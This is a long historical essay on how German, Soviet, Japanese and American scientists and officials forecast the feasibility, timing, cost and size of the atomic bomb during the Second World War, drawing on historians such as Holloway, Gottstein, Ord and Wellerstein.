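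Heisenberg gave two accounts of what he had predicted a year earlier. That evening he recalled that the Foreign Office had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had replied "with complete conviction" that they could not. The next day he said that in July 1944 he had told a senior SS officer that an American bomb was absolutely possible. He may have said both, but the second account deserves less trust because he gave it after Hiroshima had proved the prediction right.

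His statements about the critical mass are even less consistent. Gottstein lists the wartime statements, and Bernstein and Cassidy print and analyse the Farm Hall conversations in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995).

| When | Audience | Uranium-235 needed for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1942 | Army Ordnance, in an anonymous paper | 10–100 kg |
| June 1942 | Milch | A piece about the size of a pineapple |
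| Around 1942 | The inventor Manfred von Ardenne | A few kilograms |
| During the war | Hahn | 50 kg |
| 6 August 1945, before nine o'clock | Hahn and others | 2 tons, then anything from 50 to 5,000 kg |
| Later that night | Hahn | About a ton |

A pineapple-sized piece of uranium would weigh at least 20 kilograms, so most of the wartime figures are reasonable compared with the 51 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb. Heisenberg's figures on the night of Hiroshima were far too high. He explained to Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235.

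He then tried to work it out on the spot. He imagined neutrons moving randomly through the metal for 80 generations, and assumed that the lump had to be wide enough to contain their whole path. It only has to be big enough for the neutrons to keep multiplying. He also made an arithmetic mistake, since the sphere he described would have weighed about 13 tons. On 14 August he gave the other scientists a lecture with a much better theory.

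There are several explanations for the jump from kilograms to tons. The mathematician Carl Meyer suggested that Heisenberg was hiding what he knew so that he could bargain with it later. Gottstein thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had made only a rough estimate in 1942 and had since forgotten it. This is simpler than Meyer's explanation, and it fits the view of Bernstein and Cassidy, who find no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had ever done the calculation properly. It also means that three years later he could remember no calculation behind the sensible range in the army's files. Once he had a reason to, he produced a decent theory in about a week, so the problem during the war was probably not a lack of ability.

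### Whether German scientists tried

Weizsäcker gave another explanation on the night of the announcement, saying that the physicists had not built a bomb because, on principle, they had not wanted to. Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. Bagge told Diebner that the claim was absurd, though it might be true of Weizsäcker himself. Weizsäcker had also said that evening that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, in which case they had no need to hold back on principle.

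Max von Laue, a physicist at Farm Hall who had taken no part in fission research, wrote in a 1959 letter that the others worked out this version of events over meals, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. Laue heard nobody raise an ethical argument. The journalist Robert Jungk made the story famous in a 1956 book. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him on most points, rejects the story too. He writes that Heisenberg complained to Jungk about exaggerations and never claimed to have sabotaged a bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that Weizsäcker had volunteered his idea for a new explosive to the army in 1940.

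Heisenberg's weaker claim is easier to believe. He said that he had never thought the Germans would make a bomb, and that "at the bottom of my heart" he was glad to be working on a reactor. People have little reason to check a forecast that relieves them, which may be part of why he never calculated the critical mass.

Historians still disagree about how hard the Germans tried. Mark Walker, an American historian who studied the captured German reports for his doctorate, says it depends on what "try" means. In a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, he accepts that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but says that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues agree with him about the state but not about the scientists. They argue that Germany's bomb programme can't be said to have failed, because nobody ever started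 one. The uranium club did no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235 and produced nothing like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. In 1939 the United States had nine working cyclotrons, machines that could have made the first traces of plutonium. Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn, and the army gave no support to the cyclotron that Bothe was building. Members of the club also found time to publish on other subjects, including a book on cosmic rays.

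Walker's description fits the reactor experiments and Harteck's attempts to separate isotopes with centrifuges despite shortages and air raids. Popp and colleagues have a better case on the physics of the bomb. A shortage of money and materials explains why Germany had no separation plant, but Frisch and Peierls had estimated a critical mass in a few days without any equipment. Physicists working as hard as they could on a bomb would surely have made such an estimate too, and kept a record of it.

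### Right about Germany and wrong about America

The forecast that Speer heard in 1942 was partly self-fulfilling. Germany made no serious effort to build a bomb after hearing it, so the fact that it never built one is very weak evidence that the scientists had judged the time correctly. The American project is better evidence. It took just under three years at full effort, with far more money and no bombing. A German project that started in June 1942 and went equally fast would have finished in the spring of 1945, as Germany was surrendering. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium-235 bomb, and that it might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if a determined project had started by about mid-1940. Even then, they think success would have been very unlikely. Heisenberg's forecast for Germany was sound, and it rested on his correct view that separating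 isotopes would take an enormous industrial effort.

Heisenberg went wrong when he applied his judgment about Germany to other countries. According to Gottstein, he had decided by 1941 that a bomb was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies as well. Like Bohr in 1939, he recognised how large the effort would be and took this as a reason to think that nobody would make it. American secrecy helped preserve his mistake, since German intelligence apparently learned nothing of the huge workforce in Tennessee. But the Germans did have hints. Hahn could tell from what his American colleagues sent him up to 1940 that they were interested in fission, and that year Weizsäcker received a letter from an acquaintance who said he was separating isotopes with General Electric.

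The Germans also wrongly believed they were ahead in reactors. On 7 August Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not yet control atomic energy. He concluded that they had no working reactor and that the German research would still be valuable. Fermi's first reactor had started two years and eight months earlier, and no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

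## The Soviet Union and Japan

Like Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had capable physicists but took no part in the Anglo-American work. Both were short of uranium. In 1942 officials in each country had to decide whether a bomb was worth pursuing during the war. People in both countries noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A young Soviet physicist concluded that the United States had a secret project, while a committee of Japanese experts decided that not even the United States could finish a bomb before the war ended.

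### What Soviet physicists expected in 1940

Much of what English-language readers know about the Soviet project comes from the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway said Russia released a lot of material only after he had finished the book, so some details may need correcting. Peierls, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, thought Soviet nuclear physics had not been very strong. A cyclotron begun in the early 1930s did not run normally until the end of 1940. From 1937 Stalin's regime made personal contact with foreign scientists virtually impossible, and news of their work arrived late. Even so, Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron.

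Vernadsky, who had forecast in 1922 that humanity would eventually control atomic energy, persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a Uranium Commission in 1940. According to The American Spectator's 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Vernadsky's son at Yale had sent him a *New York Times* article from that May, which alerted Soviet physicists to the danger that Germans might be working on a bomb. Ord writes that Soviet intelligence's first atomic spying, also in 1940, targeted the Germans because it thought they were the most likely to succeed.

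Most Soviet experts thought that even electricity from a chain reaction was a long way off. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the general assumption before the German invasion was that nobody could develop a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. Part of the pessimism came from a 1940 calculation, recounted by Ord, in which Soviet physicists found that a reactor would need enriched uranium. The Soviet Union could not separate isotopes, so this put a reactor out of reach. The result was correct for the only reactor layout they had considered, but other layouts work with natural uranium. Rutherford had made the same kind of mistake in his "moonshine" speech.

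Soviet physicists were ahead in other respects. They had measured graphite correctly when the Germans and the British had not, and they independently worked out that a uranium-235 bomb would need fast neutrons.

In a secret letter of February 1941, reproduced by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the physicist V. A. Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to organise work at once on military uses of atomic energy. He relied on recent research papers and noted that most had appeared abroad. Four months later Germany invaded, most physicists moved to war work, and Soviet nuclear research stopped.

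### Flerov and the missing papers

Flerov thought that stopping was a mistake, but he could not persuade his colleagues or government officials to start again. In 1942 he was a 29-year-old lieutenant in the Red Army. *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography from Scientific Russia, says that he came across recent foreign journals by chance and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear programme.

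Flerov was right that the Americans had a secret project, but the missing papers were weaker evidence than they look in hindsight. Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear research for other war work, and the Americans might have done the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Flerov first put the chance of a secret American project at one in four. Suppose he also thought the papers were certain to vanish if there was a project, and had a one-in-three chance of vanishing if there wasn't. Their disappearance should then have raised his estimate to 50 percent, which would have been enough to justify writing to Stalin but far from proof.

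In Ord's account, Soviet physicists had already drawn this conclusion in 1940, which was about two years too early. Peierls, following Holloway, credits Flerov with the inference and dates it to around 1942. Both accounts may be right, since more than one person could have noticed the missing papers. Roosevelt had approved production by April 1942, but the gap in publications looked much the same whether the Americans had a committee or a factory.

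After the war, Soviet readers again learned from an American deletion. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about a problem in running reactors that American officials had meant to keep secret, so they removed it from the second release. According to Ord, the Soviets had compared the two versions sentence by sentence within months, and they inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

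### Intelligence that few scientists could read

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the spies did. A summary of the MAUD committee's findings, almost certainly from the British civil servant John Cairncross, had reached Moscow in September 1941. Soviet intelligence also had reports of a German project. Peierls thinks it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference without this intelligence.

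Stalin took about a year to act, partly because the German army was advancing into the Soviet Union and no official would have built a separation plant in the autumn of 1941. But the government also used its experts poorly. Peierls notes in The New York Review of Books that before Stalin decided, officials consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, so they could say only what an outsider would have said. Meanwhile Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the intelligence to mislead him.

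Questioning scientists who hadn't seen the reports made some sense. If they had independently judged a bomb feasible, that would have been evidence that the British documents were genuine. But the British conclusion rested on physics that a good theorist could check without trusting the spy who supplied it. Beria could have shown Soviet theorists the British figures and asked them to test them.

In October 1942 Soviet authorities chose Igor Kurchatov, a physicist from Leningrad, to lead a new project. They showed him the British reports but forbade him to share them with other scientists. According to Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov passed on what he had learned "by proposing promising lines of research" and suggesting ideas at meetings and seminars. His colleagues then investigated these for themselves. This protected the spies and produced independent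 checks, but it left his colleagues unable to judge how much confidence an idea deserved. It also made Kurchatov's reading time a bottleneck; in 1944 he noted that the latest batch of documents he had reviewed ran to about 3,000 pages.

Secrecy extended to the typists. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944), a report on the state of foreign work, the typist left a gap for the words "problem of uranium", and somebody wrote them in by hand. An editor's note to the letter describes this as standard Soviet practice.

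Kurchatov changed his forecast in March 1943, after learning from new intelligence that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. A Soviet bomb no longer depended on separating isotopes. Once Soviet physicists knew that their 1940 conclusion about reactors was wrong, they found a suitable layout almost immediately, which suggests that they needed to know a reactor was possible more than they needed instructions. They also went back to McMillan's neptunium paper, published three years earlier, and learned more about plutonium from it.

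Secrecy inside the Soviet state therefore explains only part of the eighteen months between the MAUD summary and Kurchatov's change of mind. The German invasion accounts for much of the first year, and some of the most useful intelligence was new in 1943. Secrecy did clearer harm in 1942, when the scientists Stalin's officials consulted could not see the British estimates, and afterwards, when most of Kurchatov's team still could not see them.

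Even after receiving the new intelligence, the leadership did not spend heavily on the project. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and only a couple of tonnes of uranium. In the summer of 1945, with the first American test approaching, Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were well informed about the Manhattan Project but still felt no urgency. The Carnegie Corporation of New York cites a KGB officer who attributed this lack of urgency to Beria's doubts. After Hiroshima, Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for.

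Ord calls the feasibility of the bomb one of the most important secrets of all, even though it is only the answer to a yes-or-no question. A government that doesn't know whether a bomb is possible risks spending a fortune on nothing. Spies had given the Soviet leaders the answer in 1941, but a report that might be a trick was much weaker evidence than the destruction of Hiroshima. Doubts about the source persisted even after June 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov's deputy, Yulii Khariton, still had his team check everything.

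The Soviets first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved the project one to two years. Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, puts it at two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than from American publications in August 1945. The project gained less than the twenty-nine months between those dates, plausibly because the team was small and didn't have enough uranium to build a production reactor.

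### Japan's army and navy ask separately

Japan's government learned far less about foreign work than Stalin's did, and its armed services did not pool what they knew. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) traces the army's effort to an October 1940 report by Tatsusaburo Suzuki, who wrote that a bomb was possible and that finding uranium would be a crucial problem. In April 1941 the army authorised research under Yoshio Nishina at RIKEN, a research institute near Tokyo. Nishina had studied with Bohr and, with Lawrence's help, built the first cyclotron outside the United States.

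Nishina's team first concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not technically feasible. In July 1943, according to a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Nishina estimated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium, close to the MAUD committee's 11 kilograms of uranium-235. The estimate meant little to the general who was his liaison with the army. The general asked why they shouldn't just use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive, which Nishina called nonsense.

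The navy investigated separately because the two services disliked each other. Its technical research institute convened a committee of leading physicists, which met between July 1942 and March 1943. (Other accounts have it starting in December.) Captain Yoji Ito organised the work and Nishina took the chair. Their conclusion survives mainly in later retellings, which agree on the main point:

- Shapley (1978), in *Nuclear Weapons History*, reports that the committee thought a bomb would be impossible in the current war "even" for the United States. She adds that, by another account, it thought Japan would need ten years.
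- The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives the same ten years. In its account, the committee thought the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but that neither they nor the Germans could finish one during the war.
- The American nuclear weapons expert Herbert York, quoted by Guinnessy, in *Atomic Plans Return to Japan*, believed that Nishina had said much the same about the United States at the close of the project.

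The committee was right about Japan and Germany but wrong about the United States, though it did not miss the date by much. The first American test came 28 months after the committee's last meeting and only a month before Japan surrendered. If the war had ended in June 1945, the forecast would have looked excellent, but its reasoning would have been just as poor. The committee doubted that the United States had the resources to build a bomb in time, but Ord calculates that the whole American programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending.

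### Did the experts treat America as a larger Japan?

According to an unsigned passage on the website Weapons and Warfare, the ten-year figure came from the committee's reported calculation that a bomb would take half of Japan's copper production and a tenth of its electric power, more than the economy could bear. The passage argues that the members then misjudged the United States because they didn't understand its size or industry.

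If the account of the copper and electricity is accurate, the committee's figures should have worried it, because its pessimistic forecast of ten years for Japan, scaled to American resources, implied an American bomb around 1945. If the work sped up in proportion to the resources devoted to it, a country that could spare four times as much as Japan would need two and a half years, and the American economy was several times the size of Japan's. Research doesn't speed up that neatly, but about two thirds of the American spending went on construction, which money can accelerate much more easily.

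The members probably did generalise from Japan, but if Shapley's "even" reflects what they wrote, they knew that the United States had the best chance of any country. They underestimated how much more it could spare. One member, the physicist Ryokichi Sagane, whom Ito had consulted, had worked under Lawrence at Berkeley, but he would not have learned in a laboratory how many factories the American government could build in two years. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had been naval attaché in Washington, had a better idea of American capacity. Before the war he told the prime minister that he could promise nothing beyond the first year or year and a half of fighting the United States and Britain.

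Group discussion may also have made the forecast look better supported than it was. KAKEN's *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia*, the summary of a research project led by the historian Masakatsu Yamazaki, reports that minutes of a navy council suggest Hantaro Nagaoka's strong objection influenced the committee's negative conclusion. Nagaoka was one of Japan's most senior physicists, and if the others deferred to him, their agreement added little evidence to his opinion.

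According to Weapons and Warfare, the disappearance of American papers also worried the committee. Flerov and the Japanese experts could interpret this clue the same way but reach different conclusions, because they were asking different questions. Flerov wanted to know whether the Americans were trying to make a bomb, and missing papers are evidence of that. The committee had to judge whether the Americans would finish in time, which depended on factories, money and political will. American secrecy hid nearly all the relevant evidence, but the size of the American economy was public.

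### A verdict that did not stop the work

After the committee reported, the navy's research institute lost interest in the bomb. The army kept funding Nishina, and another branch of the navy was paying for a separate project under Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto. Rumours of American and German bomb projects reached the army soon after the report, and the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, called for faster research. The army and navy combined their efforts only towards the end of the war.

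Even researchers on the army's project couldn't get help from people who already knew the methods. Shapley draws on the diary of Masa Takeuchi, whom Nishina's laboratory had assigned to separate isotopes by thermal diffusion. A colleague had used the technique on a small scale but was not on the project, so Takeuchi started from scratch. He took 18 months to build apparatus that American physicists could set up in weeks. American bombs wrecked the building in April 1945.

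Some of the scientists may never have expected a bomb. Arakatsu said after the war that he did the research to keep young scientists from being sent to fight, and some historians think Nishina used the army's interest to get money for his cyclotrons. Shapley distrusts the postwar excuses because the scientists continued the work when they could have ended it. Either way, officials who judged the chances of a bomb by the scientists' willingness to continue would have been too optimistic. By one account, officials asked Nishina the morning after Hiroshima whether Japan could have a bomb in six months.

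Fifty years later Suzuki was still optimistic, telling a reporter that with more money his 50-man team could have built a bomb within a year (*Japan Eyed Bomb, Favored Using It*, The Christian Science Monitor). His own 1940 report had identified the problem with this claim, which was the supply of uranium. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Was Japan trying to develop an atomic bomb?* (2007) puts the wartime supply at about 500 kilograms. Perfect separation would have yielded about 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 51.

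## Forecasts inside the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The Japanese experts who doubted that the United States could finish a bomb in time knew almost nothing about the American project. The people running it were at first too optimistic. On 23 May 1942 Conant met the heads of the research programmes, who had as much information as anyone in the world. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, they predicted informally that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, and possibly by January 1944. The first bomb exploded in July 1945.

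Compton's panel knew much less in 1941 but forecast the date better. In May it wrote that bombs could hardly be expected before 1945, and in November it estimated three or four years at full effort. The programme then gained money and staff, and the forecasts became more hopeful. In March 1942, Bush told the president that a bomb now looked more powerful than he had thought and seemed to need less material, and that production looked more certain (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). But by December, the estimate of the material needed had more than doubled since June.

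Competition among the forecasters was probably part of the trouble. Four methods of making bomb material were in what people on the project called a horse race, so the programme heads had a reason not to give a late date for their own method. Conant admitted to Bush that unless "everybody's hopes and ambitions" were approved, disappointed scientists might take their case to the country's leading physicists. He recommended continuing with all four methods.

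### The dates

Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves's work from September 1942. That December, the committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) forecast when the project would begin making one bomb a month. The committee saw an extremely small chance of this before June 1944, a somewhat better one before January 1945, and a good one by the end of June 1945. The forecast assumed that the project would have the highest priority for materials and staff.

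The first bomb exploded 16 days after the last of those dates, and two more followed within four weeks. The forecast was very good for one made two and a half years ahead, although "a good chance" is vague enough that a later bomb would not have proved it wrong. But someone who read only the summary at the front of the same report could easily have expected a bomb sooner, because the committee wrote there that production should start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. The next day Bush told Roosevelt that the schedule allowed for enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945. The project had made enough for about four by the middle of August.

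The project's scientists had planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, a fairly simple design that fires one piece of material into another. They then found that the plutonium from their reactors contained an isotope that would set off the reaction too early. On 17 July 1944 they gave up the plutonium gun. Plutonium could then be used only in an implosion bomb, a much harder design that compresses the material with explosives.

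Three weeks later, according to the Department of Energy, Groves gave General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, a new timetable. He promised small implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. He was more confident of a uranium gun-type bomb by 1 August, with one or two more by the end of the year. Gosling writes that only the most optimistic people on the project would have agreed with him about August, but the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, five days after Groves's date.

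The implosion forecast was less stable. In May 1944 William Parsons, who ran the ordnance work at Los Alamos, thought that with luck implosion might produce a small bomb by the end of that year. In August Groves expected one the following spring. By April 1945 scientific difficulties had "dissipated" those hopes, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. He now expected a test in early July and bombs ready to drop from late August. The late August date was too pessimistic, since the United States dropped an implosion bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

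| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Programme heads, May 1942 | Six bombs by July 1944 | Material for about four by mid-August 1945 |
| Military Policy Committee, December 1942 | A good chance of making a bomb a month by the end of June 1945 | One explosion in July 1945, two in August |
| Groves, August 1944 | Implosion bombs in April–June 1945 | First test on 16 July |
| Groves, August 1944 | Uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 | Used on 6 August |
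| Groves, April 1945 | Implosion bombs ready to drop from late August | Used on 9 August |

Ord is impressed that two such different branches of the project delivered their bombs within three days of each other, and credits this partly to very accurate timetabling. The three-day gap exaggerates the precision because it is the time between two air raids, and the plutonium design had already worked in a test in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. Ord's other explanation, that the project could put more money into whichever bomb was falling behind, seems more important. Groves largely controlled what he was forecasting, so he could act to meet a predicted date in ways that a physicist in Berlin or Tokyo could not.

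### The cost

By Ord's count, the American programme had spent $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945. At its peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, and because workers kept leaving, around half a million worked on it at some point. According to Popp and colleagues, the uranium plants in Tennessee were using close to 1 percent of the country's electricity by the end of the war. Bohr was right in 1939 that a bomb would require industry on an unprecedented scale, but the project came nowhere near turning the United States into one huge factory.

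In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, including operating costs, but the true figure was about four and a half times as much. The committee had warned that it could not estimate the amount "even approximately", and its error was far smaller than that of the MAUD committee, whose estimate for a separation plant was too low by a factor of more than 40. In April 1945 Groves was still complaining that nobody had been able to make reasonable estimates in advance. He also predicted that spending would reach $1.95 billion by the end of June. That is more than Ord's total for the end of August, so Groves seems to have overestimated, unless the two men counted different things.

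Much of the extra cost came from the electromagnetic method, which separates isotopes with magnets and which the project's own reviewers had doubted. In November 1942 a committee of industrial engineers compared ways of making bomb material. They thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success and that reactors might produce a result earliest. They did not think the electromagnetic method was practical at its existing capacity, and they recommended an electromagnetic plant costing about $10 million, mainly to produce samples for physicists to measure.

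The engineers were right about reactors, which produced the plutonium for the first explosion. They were much less accurate about gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Difficulties in making the metal membranes delayed the start of the gaseous diffusion plant until January 1945. By April the project was sending partly enriched uranium from its other plants to the electromagnetic plant for final enrichment. Building and running the electromagnetic plant took about a quarter of the project's budget, or more than $400 million. The engineers had said, however, that the electromagnetic method would deserve another look if each unit's output could be raised about fivefold.

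The idea of a horse race may have made it harder to foresee that the methods would be combined, because it encouraged people to ask which one could best do the whole job, when each was efficient at a different stage of enrichment. Thermal diffusion couldn't produce bomb-grade uranium by itself, so work on a plant began only in mid-1944, after the project's leaders saw that it could supply slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. Ord writes that chaining the methods together greatly improved efficiency. Thinking of this required no new physics, but someone had to know how all the methods were performing.

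### The size of the bomb

*Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from Groves's memoirs, describes meetings at Chicago in 1942 at which leading scientists told him their estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb was correct only to within a factor of ten. Groves found this alarming, and it made planning factories harder, but it was more useful than a single confident number would have been.

In June of that year, the project's leaders officially estimated that a bomb would need 5 to 10 kilograms of either material. In December they thought that a bomb of that size would not explode, that the critical amount was about 15 kilograms, and that an efficient bomb needed 25. They recognised that this greatly increased the cost, since they wanted a succession of bombs and would need larger plants to supply them.

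The new estimate was still too low for uranium and too high for plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, though a smaller amount would have worked. The Nagasaki bomb contained a little over 6 kilograms of plutonium. The planners of 1942 had not allowed for compression, which reduces the amount needed. These errors affected the schedule in different ways. The plants needed more time to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but because each plutonium bomb used less material than expected, several could follow the first quickly.

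The committee had a firmer basis for judging whether the material would explode at all. The engineers reported that the competent physicists agreed there was at least a 95 percent chance that uranium-235 would explode, and that only assembling enough of it for a bomb would make them surer. This is one of the few numerical feasibility forecasts in the project's records.

Their forecast of the bomb's yield was right by luck. The December report put the yield of a 10-kilogram bomb at roughly 5,000 tons of TNT, which implied 12,500 tons for a 25-kilogram bomb. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13,000 tons, but it contained twice as much uranium-235. The committee had overestimated the energy per kilogram by a factor of two and underestimated the amount of uranium-235 by the same factor. A year earlier, the Academy's panel had estimated the energy per kilogram more accurately.

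Even late in the project, insiders greatly underestimated the power of the implosion bomb. In April 1945 Groves expected it to explode with the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, and called the uranium bomb the more powerful of the two. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces the report Groves sent to Stimson, the secretary of war, two days after the July test, in which he estimated the energy at 15,000 to 20,000 tons or more. Groves called the test successful "beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone". His forecasts were off by about two weeks for the date of the test and by a factor of roughly three or four for its power. Secrecy can hardly explain these errors, because he could ask anyone on the project. Nobody had ever exploded such a bomb, and the scientists had spent the previous months struggling to make the design work.

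The uranium bomb was easier to predict, although no one had tested it either. In April, Groves estimated its yield at 8,000 to 20,000 tons. In *Plan of Operations*, dated 24 July, Groves (1945) expected more than 10,000 tons and possibly as much as 30,000. Both ranges included the actual yield, but the later one was wider.

### Cleared, but for what?

Most people on the project could not have made any of these forecasts, because compartmentalization, which Groves enforced across the army's project, kept most of the evidence from them. Hershberg writes that in the summer of 1942 it already left Conant as the only scientist able to assess results from all the research centres. The government's overall forecast then depended heavily on one chemist, who had to compare claims from specialists who mostly couldn't check one another's. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, Conant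 recalled that even a man who was more or less his deputy in defence research did not know that Conant worked on the bomb.

Oppenheimer obtained a partial exception to the secrecy rules for Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss problems with colleagues in other parts of the laboratory. This helped the people designing the bomb, but when it would be ready also depended on factories in Tennessee and Washington State.

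Secrecy also made it harder to notice when forecasts changed. Roosevelt returned Bush's early reports to him for safekeeping. Later reports went back to Groves after Roosevelt had read them, so that only one place held copies. This protected the documents, but it left the record with the men whose forecasts most needed checking, and the president had no earlier schedule on hand to compare with a new one.

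Senior military officers were often no better informed. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), Roosevelt said at a White House meeting in September 1944 that Admiral William Leahy, his own chief of staff, had recently received full information on the project. The project had by then been running at full effort for two years. The army's history, *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, states that strategic planners never considered the possibility of an atomic weapon in their deliberations. It suggests this was because of the secrecy and because, even at the end of 1944, nobody could accurately estimate when a bomb would be ready.

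The second reason is slightly overstated, because the date Groves gave Marshall that August was off by less than a week. But at the time no one could tell that this estimate was better than the ones that had already failed. Planners who had never seen the evidence behind it would have had even less reason to rely on it.

An accurate forecast could also mislead someone who lacked the background. On 24 July 1945 Stimson showed President Truman a telegram with the dates for the "tested type" of bomb, which used plutonium. The first would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. The telegram did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Wellerstein thinks it is unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would fall in rapid succession. The second bomb of the tested type was also ahead of schedule, and on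 10 August Groves told Marshall that it could be used within about a week.

### Doubts about plutonium

Other errors came from people who had the relevant information but gave it too little weight. Conant knew about the plutonium work at Chicago from the start but distrusted it. He suspected that its supporters cared as much about nuclear power as about a bomb, and he was uneasy about planning factories around an element that nobody had yet produced in visible quantities. In November 1942 he received conflicting estimates of how pure plutonium would have to be, and ordered a review. Compton asked him to have faith, but after seeing a pessimistic calculation by a British scientist, Conant wrote to Compton that he would hate the record to show that "under the enthusiasm of the chase American scientists lost their critical acumen".

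Conant was too sceptical about plutonium overall, since it fuelled two of the three bombs exploded in 1945, but his worry about impurities was well founded. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had also warned that plutonium left in a reactor would probably pick up the troublesome isotope. Yet the laboratory concentrated on the gun until 1944. According to the Department of Energy, Parsons gave implosion a low priority because the gun design seemed so simple and practical. The mathematician John von Neumann helped revive interest in implosion when he visited in the autumn of 1943, more than nine months before the plutonium gun had to be abandoned.

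A second surprise came when the first large reactor in Washington State shut down soon after starting in late September 1944. Popp and colleagues record that xenon, a gas that fission produces, was absorbing its neutrons. American officials later deleted this problem from the Smyth Report, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion. The shutdown was temporary, and by February 1945 two more reactors were running and the first batches of plutonium were on their way to Los Alamos.

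Better forecasts of these difficulties might not have led to a better decision. Ord suggests that if the Americans had foreseen early on that plutonium would require implosion, they might well have abandoned plutonium. In 1942 they had not shown that implosion could work, and Conant was already looking for reasons to doubt the Chicago programme. Without plutonium, the United States would have had enough material for only one bomb in August 1945.

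## Estimating a rival's bomb: Germany to 1944, the Soviet Union to 1949

The people who forecast the American bomb also had to guess when other countries might have one, with far less evidence. In June 1942 Compton warned that German bombs could fall on the Allies in 1943, but Germany never came close to making one. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested it in August 1949. The two American forecasts were badly wrong in opposite directions, even though both rivals kept their work secret.

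### Why the Allies assumed a German lead

American scientists had good reasons in 1942 to fear a German bomb, which Houghton (2013) describes in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a study of American atomic intelligence. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had a research programme. It also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, ore captured in Belgium and the heavy-water plant in Norway. Many leading physicists on the American project had trained in Germany and thought its scientists were at least as good as they were. In the summer of 1939 several of them had urged Heisenberg to take a job in the United States, but he had gone home. Their estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to two or three years.

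None of this showed what the Germans were doing. To get a date, American scientists took their own schedule and allowed for a German head start. The chemist Harold Urey assumed that Germany had started a year earlier and that an American separation plant would take two more years, so he expected a German plant by the summer of 1943. Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. But the American schedule was about a year too optimistic, so even if Germany had been a year ahead, Compton's date would have been too early.

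Rumours made the estimates worse. On 1 June 1942 Szilard told Compton that a friend had heard from the son of a German physicist that the Germans had a chain reaction going. By mid-July Compton was telling Conant of "apparently reliable information" that they had succeeded, and guessed that their reactor had been running for two or three months. He was probably repeating Szilard's story without saying where it came from. The story was false. Some scientists on the project sent their families to the country because they were sure that Germany would drop radioactive material on Chicago at Christmas.

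In the December 1942 report that accurately forecast American production, Bush admitted that "almost no real information is available" about Germany. He still thought it "entirely possible" that the Germans were six months or a year ahead.

### Silence as a sign of secrecy

The Allies learned a good deal about German rockets, because people on the ground could watch the test flights, but they heard very little about uranium. According to Houghton, the Americans took the lack of news to mean that Germany was guarding its uranium project especially carefully. German journals were still printing articles on atomic physics and isotope separation, which American censors would have stopped, and the Americans decided that the Nazis were publishing them to make the Allies think Germany had given up.

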